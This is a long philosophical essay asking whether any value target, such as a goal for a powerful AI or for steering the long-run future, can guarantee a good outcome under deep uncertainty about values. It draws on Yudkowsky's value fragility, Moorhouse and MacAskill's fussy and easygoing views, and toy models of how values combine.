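# Can Any Value Target Guarantee a Good Outcome When We Are Deeply Uncertain About Values?

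## Value targets, guarantees and deep uncertainty about values

A value target is a description of a good outcome, or of a procedure for finding one, that somebody commits to pursuing. Founders of states and religions choose value targets, which their successors can usually revise. Ethicists and decision theorists also study a case with less room for revision, in which a person or group who could steer the long-run future, or give a very powerful agent its goal, must choose a target without knowing which values are right. Does any target guarantee a good outcome, even if the chooser achieves exactly what it describes?

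Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals), imagines the ancient Greeks building an all-powerful machine and having to give it a goal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page about a goal Yudkowsky proposed for such a machine, Greeks who wrote in their own values directly would have asked for glorious death in combat. The machine would have pursued that goal, and nobody could have changed it afterwards. The example caricatures history, since the Greeks disagreed among themselves about the good life. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, has a more defensible version. In it, Archimedes of Syracuse builds a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed copy of the Greek moral code, which permitted slavery.

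### What the Greeks could have done better

Telling the Greeks to write in our values would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe that ours were better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice either, because random changes to a moral code occasionally produce a good new idea but are mostly folly or gibberish.

Designers might tell the machine to work out what is right and then do it. The objection on Arbital is that "right" is only a word, and a machine needs a question whose answer it can compute. Asking it to predict what people will believe in a thousand years and act on that also fails, because the machine's own actions would shape those beliefs, and a civilisation left to itself might have drifted into something worthless by then.

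We still need to say which changes of mind count as improvements. The candidates on Arbital are changes that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better. Extrapolated volition, a target built from these changes, is what a person would want after going through them.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tests advice of this kind by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine. They have technical skill and a real fear of getting things wrong, but they keep their own values. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew building the same machine. "Study the Qur'an" is useless, since he would never do it. The advice has to be general enough to rescue someone from errors he cannot see, and the programmers must then follow it themselves. Anyone who thinks the programmers need such advice should also ask what advice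 the programmers would want to give in return.

We are better placed than the Greeks in one respect, because we can look back on a long record of moral change and know that confident people have been badly wrong. But that record contains only the errors that somebody noticed. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid a moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that the wrong was often not obvious even to its victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true today, citing the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms each year.

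They also list what people with different moral outlooks would call today's catastrophe. For opponents of abortion it is more than 70 million abortions a year, for cosmopolitans the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and for many religious believers that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. The list shows how few outlooks find the present world acceptable. It isn't evidence that any particular item is a catastrophe, because the outlooks contradict one another. But if even one of the harsher outlooks is correct, a large part of humanity now tolerates a grave wrong, much as the Greeks did.

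We also can't check a value target by looking at the future it would produce and seeing whether we approve. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He goes as far as to say that any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us. A few past centuries don't justify the word "guaranteed", but the check is still unreliable because our present disgust or approval is poor evidence of whether an outcome is good.

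### Targets, views and missed value

A value view is a candidate account of what makes outcomes better or worse. One value view counts only the quality of conscious experience. Another gives great weight to untouched nature, so settling other star systems might itself be a catastrophe. Missed value is the gap, on a given value view, between the actual outcome and the best feasible one. For example, a world full of glorious deaths has no missed value on the view held by the Greeks in the example, but misses nearly all the feasible value on ours.

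Some value targets state what is good, while others name a procedure for finding it. An example of the first kind is the utilitarian vision of AI that Gabriel (2020) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, on which the technology should create the greatest happiness for the largest number of people or sentient creatures. "Do whatever people would want if they knew more" is an example of the second kind, and someone can adopt it without knowing what the result of the procedure will be.

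They also differ in whom they favour. An impartial target gives no special weight to the chooser or the chooser's group, and a partial target does. The authors of a procedure can consult everyone alive, or they can consult only the people who paid for the project. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | States the good | Names a procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Impartial** | The greatest happiness for all sentient creatures | Whatever everyone alive would want if they knew more |
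| **Partial** | The lasting glory of the chooser's own city | Whatever the project's funders would want if they knew more |

An impartial target can still be wrong, because impartiality concerns only how a target distributes weight. The Greeks could have wished a glorious death on every human being, foreigners included, and that target would have been perfectly impartial.

Someone who chooses a procedure must still make moral decisions, and can choose the wrong procedure. Gabriel considers methods by which a machine would learn values from examples of human conduct, and finds that each requires somebody to decide who counts as a moral expert, or whose behaviour to include in the data and whether to leave out sociopaths.

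### Why the uncertainty is deep

Someone who bets on a fair die does not know which face will come up, but she knows that each of the six faces has a one-in-six chance and that the winnings come in the same currency whichever face wins. She can therefore work out before the throw whether the bet is worth taking.

Researchers who advise on long-range policy use the term "deep uncertainty." RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel sort uncertainty into levels. At their fourth level, people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood.

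Uncertainty about values is deep in much the same way. There are no agreed probabilities for competing views. A chooser can assign 30% to one view and 10% to another, and some philosophers think she should, but an equally careful person may assign quite different numbers, and no outcome will ever show whose were more accurate. There is also no common scale for comparing what is at stake. Someone who believes in filling the galaxy with happy lives and someone who believes in leaving it untouched each regard the other's plan as an enormous loss, and we don't know how to convert one loss into the other.

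The list of views is also incomplete, and this may be the hardest problem to fix. An ancient Greek who wrote down every view about value he had heard of would have had nothing on the moral status of digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill name a dozen or so ways in which a prosperous future could go morally wrong, but they say their own list is probably far from exhaustive, and that the real dangers may come from issues few people have yet recognised.

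### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

We need a scale to measure how far an outcome falls short. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0, meaning the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor. They set a best feasible future at 1, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Such a future is exceptionally good, but not the best imaginable.

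Gambles fix the numbers in between. Take some future F and a person who holds a given value view. Offer her a choice between F for certain and a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. At some p she will be indifferent, and that p is the value of F on her view:

V(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The missed value is 1 − V(F). If she is indifferent between F and a one-in-five chance of the best feasible future, F has a value of 0.2 and its missed value is 0.8. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

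A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and a near-best future (Moorhouse and MacAskill also call it a eutopia) at least 0.9. A future could be free, peaceful and happy and still fall below 0.5. We should then prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to that future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill concede is not intuitive. They attach no special importance to the 0.5 threshold, since on their definition a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The threshold is useful because it separates futures that realise most of what was possible from futures that do not.

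The scale applies only to value views that can rank every pair of prospects and that treat gambles consistently. Some reasonable views hold that certain outcomes are not comparable, and those views yield no such scores. More importantly, each view has its own scale, so a score of 0.5 on one view need not represent the same amount of good as 0.5 on another.

### The question

In these terms, the question is whether there is a value target that, if the chooser hits it, guarantees an outcome that is good enough on every value view that remains plausible. "Good enough" can mean mostly-great, and a lower standard makes the problem easier.

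For any single value view, the obvious target is whatever that view ranks highest. A guarantee requires one target for every plausible view, so every outcome that counts as hitting it must clear the bar on all of them. How hard this is depends on which views we count as plausible. If we include the view that only the number of paperclips counts, no target that leaves room for anything else is safe. A guarantee is trivial if we include only our favourite view, and the Greeks would have given themselves the same guarantee by including only theirs.

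Aiming to do well on average across moral views is different from guaranteeing a good outcome on each of them. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes a theory on which we should handle moral uncertainty the way expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts, by weighting each view's verdict by its probability. An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how far such an average can be from a guarantee. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with very little suffering, and score it on three utilitarian views, to which they give equal probability. It scores 0.8 on the two views that put an upper limit on how valuable a future can be, and 0.0001 on the third, which has no limit and on which a vastly larger civilisation would be far better. The average is about 0.53. Judged by that average, this future can be called mostly-great,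 even though on one of the three views it achieves almost none of the possible value. A future that scored 0.51 on all three would have a lower average but would count as mostly-great on each view.

Averaging also needs probabilities and a common scale, which we lack under deep uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that giving every view the same 0 and 1 before averaging is arbitrary. A guarantee needs neither probabilities nor a common scale, because it compares each outcome only with the best feasible outcome on the same view. But it does need the list of plausible views, so the gaps in that list threaten it directly.

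Avoiding the worst outcomes is a weaker aim than guaranteeing a good one. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best scheme. He notes that a system could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. On the scale, a target that scores 0.05 on every view never does worse than extinction, but it misses 95% of what was feasible. A cautious chooser can always pick, from a given set of targets, the one whose lowest score on any view is highest, but that score may be 0.02.

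Moorhouse and MacAskill judge that there is "often no safe option" that would guarantee a great outcome according to most reasonable moral perspectives. This claim is stronger than a plain no to the question above, which asks about "every" perspective rather than "most". But they reach it through examples, which cannot rule out a target that nobody has thought of.

All of this assumes that the chooser hits the target, and engineers have good reason to worry about missing it. Yudkowsky mentions a machine that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which nobody intended. Gabriel assigns such failures of execution to the technical part of alignment. The normative part concerns what values a machine should have, and Yudkowsky's complaint that rival proposals "would fail even if they succeeded" belongs there. Ethicists routinely make a similar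 simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that many of their debates involve agents who know exactly what their actions will bring about.

Assuming that the chooser is certain to hit the chosen target leaves out a possible difficulty. Gabriel doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values they like, because their methods may make some values easier to encode than others. Some targets may therefore be out of reach in practice. But that can only shrink the set of targets to choose from, so if no target guarantees a good outcome even when the chooser is certain to hit it, better engineering will not change that.

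## How missing one value can lose most of the good

A chooser who gets nine values out of ten right and hits that target exactly may still end up with far less than 90% of the feasible value. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialing a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone who is 90% like her friend.

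The entry distinguishes the complexity of human values from their fragility. Values are complex if a few simple rules cannot sum them up, and fragile if leaving out a small part could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. They could be complex without being fragile if, for instance, each item on a very long list contributed a small share of the total value.

The claim that value is fragile goes back to Yudkowsky. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A second mind has the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and found love when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them (Yudkowsky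 says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible). He thinks each omission would leave a future of almost no worth. He claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would be enough to do this, not that it is true of every value.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill turn the idea into a toy model. Suppose that the value of a future depends on N factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, that each factor has a score x between 0 and 1, and that the scores multiply:

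V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

A world of happy, free clones scores well on happiness and autonomy but badly on diversity, and that one low score makes the product of the scores low. For example, the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. Replacing the 0.03 with 0.9 raises the product to about 0.64.

If each score is drawn independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected average is 0.5 for any number of scores, but the expected product of N scores is 1/2^N. With five scores that is 1/32, or about 0.03, and three quarters of futures have a product below 0.034. The 99.9th centile, which represents the best feasible future in this model, is 0.48.

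A mostly-great future needs half of 0.48, which is 0.24. The chance that the product of five such scores reaches some value v is

P(V ≥ v) = 1 − v × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/v)

For v = 0.24, L is about 1.43 and the bracket comes to about 4.10, so the chance of scoring at least 0.24 is about 1.5%. A future that scores 0.75 on all five factors falls just short, since 0.75⁵ is 0.237. The toy model slightly overstates this chance because it uses the 99.9th centile as its benchmark, while Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future using the 99.99th. At the 99.99th centile, the best feasible future scores about 0.64, and only 0.6% of draws reach half of that.

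These draws represent futures that nobody steers towards the best outcome. A chooser who hits a target exactly does better, because she can set every factor the target covers. If the target covers all but one factor, she can set those to 1 and leave the last to chance. V then equals the last factor's score, so she has an even chance of reaching 0.5. If the target misses two factors, her chance falls to 15%, and if it misses three, to 3%.

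Omitting one value need not lose most of the good if the missing factor is left to chance. The result is much worse if pursuing the other values pushes that factor towards zero, which can happen when the omitted value competes with those in the target. In the boredom example, variety would get in the way of replaying the best experience, so the mind eliminates it.

A chooser can also consider an issue and get it wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future with vast numbers of digital beings. If humans own these beings like any other software, the beings may live far worse lives than they could have, and owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its work. If the beings get full rights, including the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and control how society runs. On views that give human values special importance, that would lose nearly everything. Moorhouse and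 MacAskill also describe a liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because people regard them as unnatural. People in either future might be quite content, so we couldn't rely on complaints to reveal the error.

### How much depends on multiplication

The 1.5% figure depends on several modelling choices, and we can check which matter most by changing one at a time. The table compares the original model with two variants, one in which the five factors always have the same score and one in which value is the average of the five factors.

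| How the five factors combine | Mean value | 99.9th centile | Share of draws with at least half of the 99.9th centile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of independent scores | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Product of identical scores | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Average of independent scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The loss from missing one value depends partly on whether values are independent, but far more on whether they multiply together. If they add up instead, most random futures are mostly-great, and a target that gets four of five values right captures at least 80% of the maximum.

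The evidence for multiplication is mostly analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that personal wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were a product of several factors. But wealth is a means to other things, so its distribution tells us little about how the things we value for their own sake combine. Their other analogy is closer. A person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may be nearer to the median level of wellbeing than to the highest. This shows that one serious problem can make a life much worse, but not that the rest of her life would lose all its value as the pain increased, which a strict product implies.

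Some values probably multiply and others don't. Consciousness is a good candidate for a multiplying factor, since on many views nothing in a universe without experience is worth much. Music probably isn't one, because a world without it would be worse but still worth having. This fits Yudkowsky's qualification that only some losses destroy everything. A chooser who leaves out a value would need to know which sort it is, and the toy model doesn't show which.

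The number of factors is also arbitrary. Autonomy, for example, could count as one factor or three. Half of all draws are mostly-great with one factor, 17% with two, and 1.5% with five. Dividing the same concerns into more factors therefore makes good futures seem rarer, even though the futures are the same.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, objects that scores between 0 and 1 cannot represent futures worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. The objection is right, and allowing negative scores would not fix the problem, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. The model is therefore useful only for futures better than extinction, where it describes how they fall short.

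The same post considers a case with hundreds of factors. An average future might then have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one (in the toy model, about 66 factors are enough to bring the mean that low). Work on improving the future could then matter more than work on survival, even if attempts to improve it hardly ever succeeded. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that if value is that fragile, people who fix some of the factors will still get many others wrong. They might raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, a tenfold improvement that still leaves almost all the value lost. The commenter thought there was more to gain from preventing catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, in worlds where civilisation would otherwise get things right by default.

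MacAskill accepted the point for a hundred factors but not for five. He replied that when there are few factors, someone could make the difference in a world that already has all but one of them right, or could improve all of them together. The second suggestion drops the assumption that the factors are independent, and the table shows that this helps a good deal. But correcting one mistake in a target still gains little if several others remain.

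### Fat-tailed value

A second argument doesn't depend on how we count factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value produced by different uses of the same resources has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few uses are far better than ordinary good ones. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are distributed this way.

Take a view on which each region of space and time adds its own value to the total, whatever happens elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter must then yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. It might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If a civilisation uses a share f of the accessible resources, and what it builds is on average e times as efficient as the best arrangement, then roughly

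V = f × e

A civilisation that uses 80% of the resources at 60% of the best efficiency gets 48% of the best achievable value, just short of mostly-great. If only a tiny fraction of possible uses of resources reach even half of the best efficiency, nearly every civilisation will fall much further short.

As evidence for a fat tail, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They concede that both were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But the respondents were rating remembered intensity, not value, and the ratings come only from human brains.

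The argument depends on value having a fat tail among the things civilisations would be likely to build, and we know very little about those. Most possible arrangements of matter are surely worth nothing, but civilisations don't choose arrangements at random. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if we think the distribution may be fat-tailed, that is enough to make our expected distribution fat-tailed, because that possibility supplies nearly all the extreme values. They are right about the expected distribution, but someone who thinks a fat tail only 10% likely can still think it 90% likely that ordinary good uses come close to the best.

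The two arguments are also not fully independent. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that efficiency may itself be a product of performance on many dimensions, which would make it fat-tailed. If so, doubts about multiplication weaken both arguments.

### Unbounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which value views make a good future hard to reach. They call a view fussy if very few futures, weighted by likelihood, are mostly-great on it, and easygoing if many are. A view counts as fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is below about 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. The toy model falls on either side of that line, depending on which centile we use.

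On an unbounded view, a future can in principle have any amount of value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since more happy people always add more value. The most plausible unbounded views are linear, meaning that the best achievable value grows in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but no other galaxy would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the feasible value. On a linear view, a mostly-great future must use most of the accessible universe, which is enough to make the view fussy, and must also use it in nearly the most efficient way.

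Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources. Such views imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources. They think these share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

Linear views also have an obvious problem. They rank common-sense utopia, the free and happy world of a hundred billion people from the previous section, far below a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction, because that utopia stays within our solar system. Someone can accept this ranking and still think it would be wrong to take the gamble, if they also accept a rule against such risks. But many people will find the ranking itself absurd, which gives them a reason to think that value is bounded.

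### Bounds on the universe and bounds on humanity

A bound makes a view easygoing only if humanity can get near it, so it matters what the bound applies to. The most natural bounded view applies it to the universe as a whole. Let X be the value that exists elsewhere, h the value that humanity adds, and v the function that turns these amounts into overall value. The function flattens as it nears its upper bound. But if X is enormous compared with h, our contribution lies on a very short stretch of the curve, which is almost straight:

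v(X + h) − v(X) ≈ v′(X) × h

The slope v′(X) hardly changes over that stretch, so twice as much h adds about twice as much value. When we divide by the best feasible contribution to get a score between 0 and 1, the slope cancels. The scores are then nearly the same as on a linear view, so these views are fussy too.

The step from bounded to linear requires a great deal of value elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite, so it very likely contains vast numbers of other civilisations. If we were alone, X would be small, the curve would bend within our reach, and the same view could become easygoing. It seems odd that, on this view, the merit of common-sense utopia depends on whether civilisations we will never meet exist.

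We can avoid this by bounding only the difference that humanity makes. One objection is that such a view can violate stochastic dominance, meaning it can rank one option above another even though the second gives at least as good a chance of the universe reaching any given level of value. The bound must also be low, or the curve will again be nearly straight over everything humanity could achieve. Even with a low bound, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads.

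A view can add up all the goods and apply the bounded function, do the same for the bads, and then combine the two results. Or it can subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the function once. To compare them, take a function with an upper bound of 1:

v(x) = x / (1 + x) for goods, with the same curve downwards for bads

One unit is the amount of good in common-sense utopia, which scores 0.5. The Moorhouse and MacAskill essay compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. If we count goods and bads separately, the first future scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41. If we count them jointly, it scores 9/10, or 0.90. The second future scores 5/6, or 0.83, under both methods.

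Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars it can reach, and everything is wonderful except around a single star, where there is one unit of bad. On separate counting, the goods add almost exactly 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future falls just short of mostly-great. If the bads have no lower bound, or weigh more than the goods, even less than this one part in 10²² is enough. Separate counting is fussy because it requires a future with practically nothing bad in it.

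Raising the bound on a bounded view doesn't solve the problem, because a higher bound brings the view closer to a linear one. If it takes a million common-sense utopias to reach 0.5, the view allows for about a million units of bad, but a single common-sense utopia scores only about a millionth.

Joint counting does give an easygoing view. With the same function, a civilisation in which 40% of the stars hold misery and 60% hold an equal intensity of happiness scores almost 1, because the surplus of good is astronomically large. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can then decide whether a future is mostly-great. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel the goods elsewhere, the future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly-great.

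Joint counting also has trouble with very bad futures. If value has no lower bound, a small chance of disaster can outweigh a near-certain success. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future an illustrative score of −10,000, so a one-in-10,000 chance of it cancels out a near-certain best feasible future. Someone with this view might prefer extinction to taking the risk. If value has a lower bound, someone already in a terrible world could accept an even chance of any amount of further suffering in return for an even chance of enough good to offset the existing suffering.

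### Are easygoing views implausible?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views make up a small share of the possible views and are not very plausible. The objections to joint counting are serious, but the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy also have unattractive implications. On separate counting, the civilisation with one bad star out of 10²² is worth about the same as common-sense utopia around a single star, which is at least as hard to believe as scale-tipping. On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a certain common-sense utopia. If bad implications were enough to rule out a view, we would have to reject most views on both sides.

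A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* found separate counting quite implausible for another reason: it's hard to say whether we should count moments, whole lives or galaxies. The choice greatly affects how narrow the target is. A happy life with one painful afternoon contains something bad if we count moments, but not if we count lives. If we count lives, a civilisation in which every life goes well has no bads, so separate counting becomes much easier to satisfy.

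The same commenter proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others would hardly change either number, so their product would hardly change. MacAskill agreed that this was neat and traced the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But he said the bound would still have to apply to the difference humanity makes, and that the view would probably favour near-term extinction. The commenter accepted these as important weaknesses. The proposal therefore answers one objection to easygoing views but not the others.

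MacAskill has since worked on a different kind of bounded view, which is also fussy. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), a draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney, describes a view on which the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. It compares possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each experience lights up its own point and those nearby, but extra light adds less and less value in areas that are already bright. The best future lights up as much of the wheel as possible, so a future that just repeats one perfect experience falls well short of it.

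This theory of value incorporates Yudkowsky's boredom example. But a value target that includes variety could still fail. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill considers a future full of joyful and very diverse lives that all descend from or resemble human ones. If it had no alien or inhuman forms of life, it might cover only a small part of the range of possible lives and miss most of the possible value.

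Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth caring about by living in different ways, and that a theorist can't rank futures without knowing what those people will discover. MacAskill does admit in his draft that he chose the mathematical structure to give the results he wanted, rather than deriving it from independent facts. The essay's objection casts doubt on anybody's ability to say how wide the target is, but it doesn't show that good futures are easy to reach, and the essay grants that some futures are much better than others.

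Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey also leaves out views on which some outcomes are not comparable, and counting mathematical forms doesn't show how likely each one is to be right. Many people hold something like what Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism, the view that abundance and freedom to live as one chooses are basically enough. Most ways of writing down a value function are fussy, but that isn't strong evidence against this view. The trouble its supporters have writing it down without strange results is better evidence.

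### Splendid futures with low scores

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001 on the unbounded view, even though it would be a far better world than any that humans have lived in. The score measures how far this utopia falls short of the best feasible future, not how good life is for its people. They would be exactly as happy whether the best feasible future was twice as good as theirs or a billion times as good.

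A future's score, as a fraction of the best feasible future, can also change when nothing in that future does. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that in about the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery cut the score of any solar-system utopia by the same factor. Such fractions are a reasonable measure for a chooser who really could reach the rest of the universe, but they are misleading for judging whether a future is worth having.

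The benchmark may even be too low. Another commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether the best 0.01% of futures might contain most of the value. In the toy model, the "best feasible" future is the 99.9th centile, which is worth only 0.48, less than half as much as a perfect future. An ordinary civilisation can ignore better futures because they are so unlikely, but a chooser who is certain to hit her target has to consider them, since she could aim at one directly.

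The scores are defined by gambles, so they have consequences for what we should prefer. The summary describes a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill say their intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia. Anyone who keeps that preference after reflection values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1, which is incompatible with linear views and many others.

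They think the intuition is mistaken, and part of their explanation is psychological. We tend to imagine that life would be nearly perfect if we had some particular thing, but when we get it we want something else. We may imagine ideal societies in the same way, and so underestimate how much better the best futures are than common-sense utopia. But this tendency could explain the intuition even if the intuition were correct, so someone could accept the psychology and still hold that once everyone is free and flourishing, most of what matters has been achieved.

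A chooser who wants a guarantee can't settle the matter by siding with that person, unless she can also rule out the linear views.

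## When a guarantee is possible and when it fails

A chooser who wants a guarantee can start by listing, for each plausible value view, the feasible outcomes that are good enough on that view. If some outcome appears on every list, a guarantee is possible. If none does, no target can provide one, because hitting a target always produces some feasible outcome. With Vᵢ(o) for the score of outcome o on view i, and b for the bar, she needs a feasible o such that

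Vᵢ(o) ≥ b for every plausible view i

For a mostly-great future, b is 0.5.

She must also describe the target precisely enough that every outcome that hits it is acceptable. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) gives an example. Alice wants nobody else to eat cake, Bob wants nobody else to eat pie, and both value fairness. One day Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. A machine that aims at fairness can allow both or forbid both, but on Worley's reading of the Golden Rule, only forbidding both complies with it. If the Golden Rule is the correct moral principle, "be fair" is too loose a target because only one of the two fair outcomes is acceptable.

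### Opposed views and easily satisfied views

Two exactly opposed views make a guarantee impossible. Suppose that whatever makes an outcome better on one view makes it worse on the other, in a fixed proportion k. Extinction scores 0 on both, so

V₂(o) = −k × V₁(o), with k greater than 0

Any outcome that is better than extinction on one view is then worse than extinction on the other, so the chooser cannot guarantee even a slight improvement on extinction, let alone a mostly-great future.

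Few real disagreements are so complete. Deep ecologists value wild nature for its own sake, while some animal welfarists would like to remove wild animals whose lives are full of suffering. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of these animals. They start with those the ecologists care about least, keep copies of everything to preserve diversity, and add robots and simulated animals that do not suffer. The ecologists might find this 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 out of 100 for certain, compared with an expected 50 from a fight at even odds. Center on Long-Term Risk expects gains of this kind whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites.

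The numbers are illustrative, and zero stands for total defeat rather than extinction. If the ecologists think total defeat is exactly as bad as extinction, 60 out of 100 becomes 0.6 on the scale used here, which counts as mostly-great. If they think defeat is as far below extinction as victory is above it, defeat scores −1 and the compromise scores −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2. Both sides would still prefer the compromise to a fight, but it would not count as mostly-great.

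A good outcome is much easier to guarantee if some of the views are easy to satisfy. Suppose one view requires only a common-sense utopia in our solar system and gives no weight to anything beyond it, while the other is a linear view, on which value grows in proportion to resources. The chooser can build the utopia here and use the remaining galaxies in whatever way the linear view ranks highest. The result scores almost exactly 1 on both views. This works only because the first view is indifferent to the other galaxies, and the two views would conflict if it counted what fills them as very bad.

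Counting can sometimes prove that a guarantee exists. Suppose there is a finite list of feasible outcomes and each of n views rules out at most a fraction r of them. Together the views rule out at most a fraction n × r, so if that is less than 1, at least one outcome is acceptable to all of them. For example, twenty views that each rule out 4% leave at least a fifth of the list. Counting can't prove a guarantee for two or more fussy views, which each rule out more than 99%, though such views might still agree on a rare outcome.

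A guarantee is therefore possible even when a view accepts only a narrow range of outcomes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them. Similarly, a chooser who always achieves the outcome she aims for can satisfy any single fussy view. If she has several such views, she can satisfy them all only if their ranges of acceptable outcomes overlap, and skill in aiming cannot make them overlap.

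### Sharing resources among n views

An invented example, not taken from the literature, shows how fast a guarantee can shrink. There is a fixed stock of resources and there are n plausible views. On each view, only the resources devoted to its own favoured use have value, and value is proportional to the share they make up. If view i gets a share sᵢ, then

Vᵢ = sᵢ, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ 1

If each of n views scores at least b, the shares add up to at least n × b. They cannot total more than 1, so b is at most 1/n. An equal split achieves this. With two views it guarantees 0.5, which just qualifies as mostly-great. With three views the best guarantee is a third, so no split can guarantee one half once there are three or more. With twenty views the best guarantee is 0.05.

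Drawing lots for the whole stock doesn't help. It gives each view an expected score of 1/n, but after the draw one view scores 1 and all the others score 0.

Now suppose that on view 1 the use favoured by view 2 is a positive harm, as factory farms are on most views that give weight to animals:

V₁ = s₁ − c × s₂

An equal split now scores only (1 − c)/n on view 1. That is zero if c is 1, and worse than extinction if c is larger. The chooser can compensate by giving view 1 a bigger share. To bring every view up to b, she needs b for each of the n views and a further c × b to offset the harm, so

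(n + c) × b = 1, which gives b = 1/(n + c)

Even the modest guarantee of 1/n no longer holds. The table compares this case, with c set to 1, to the original case and a more favorable one. In the more favorable case, a view's score is the square root of its share, so the first resources it receives add the most to its score.

| Number of views | Score is the square root of the share | Score is the share | Score is the share, and one view counts another's use as a harm |
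| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
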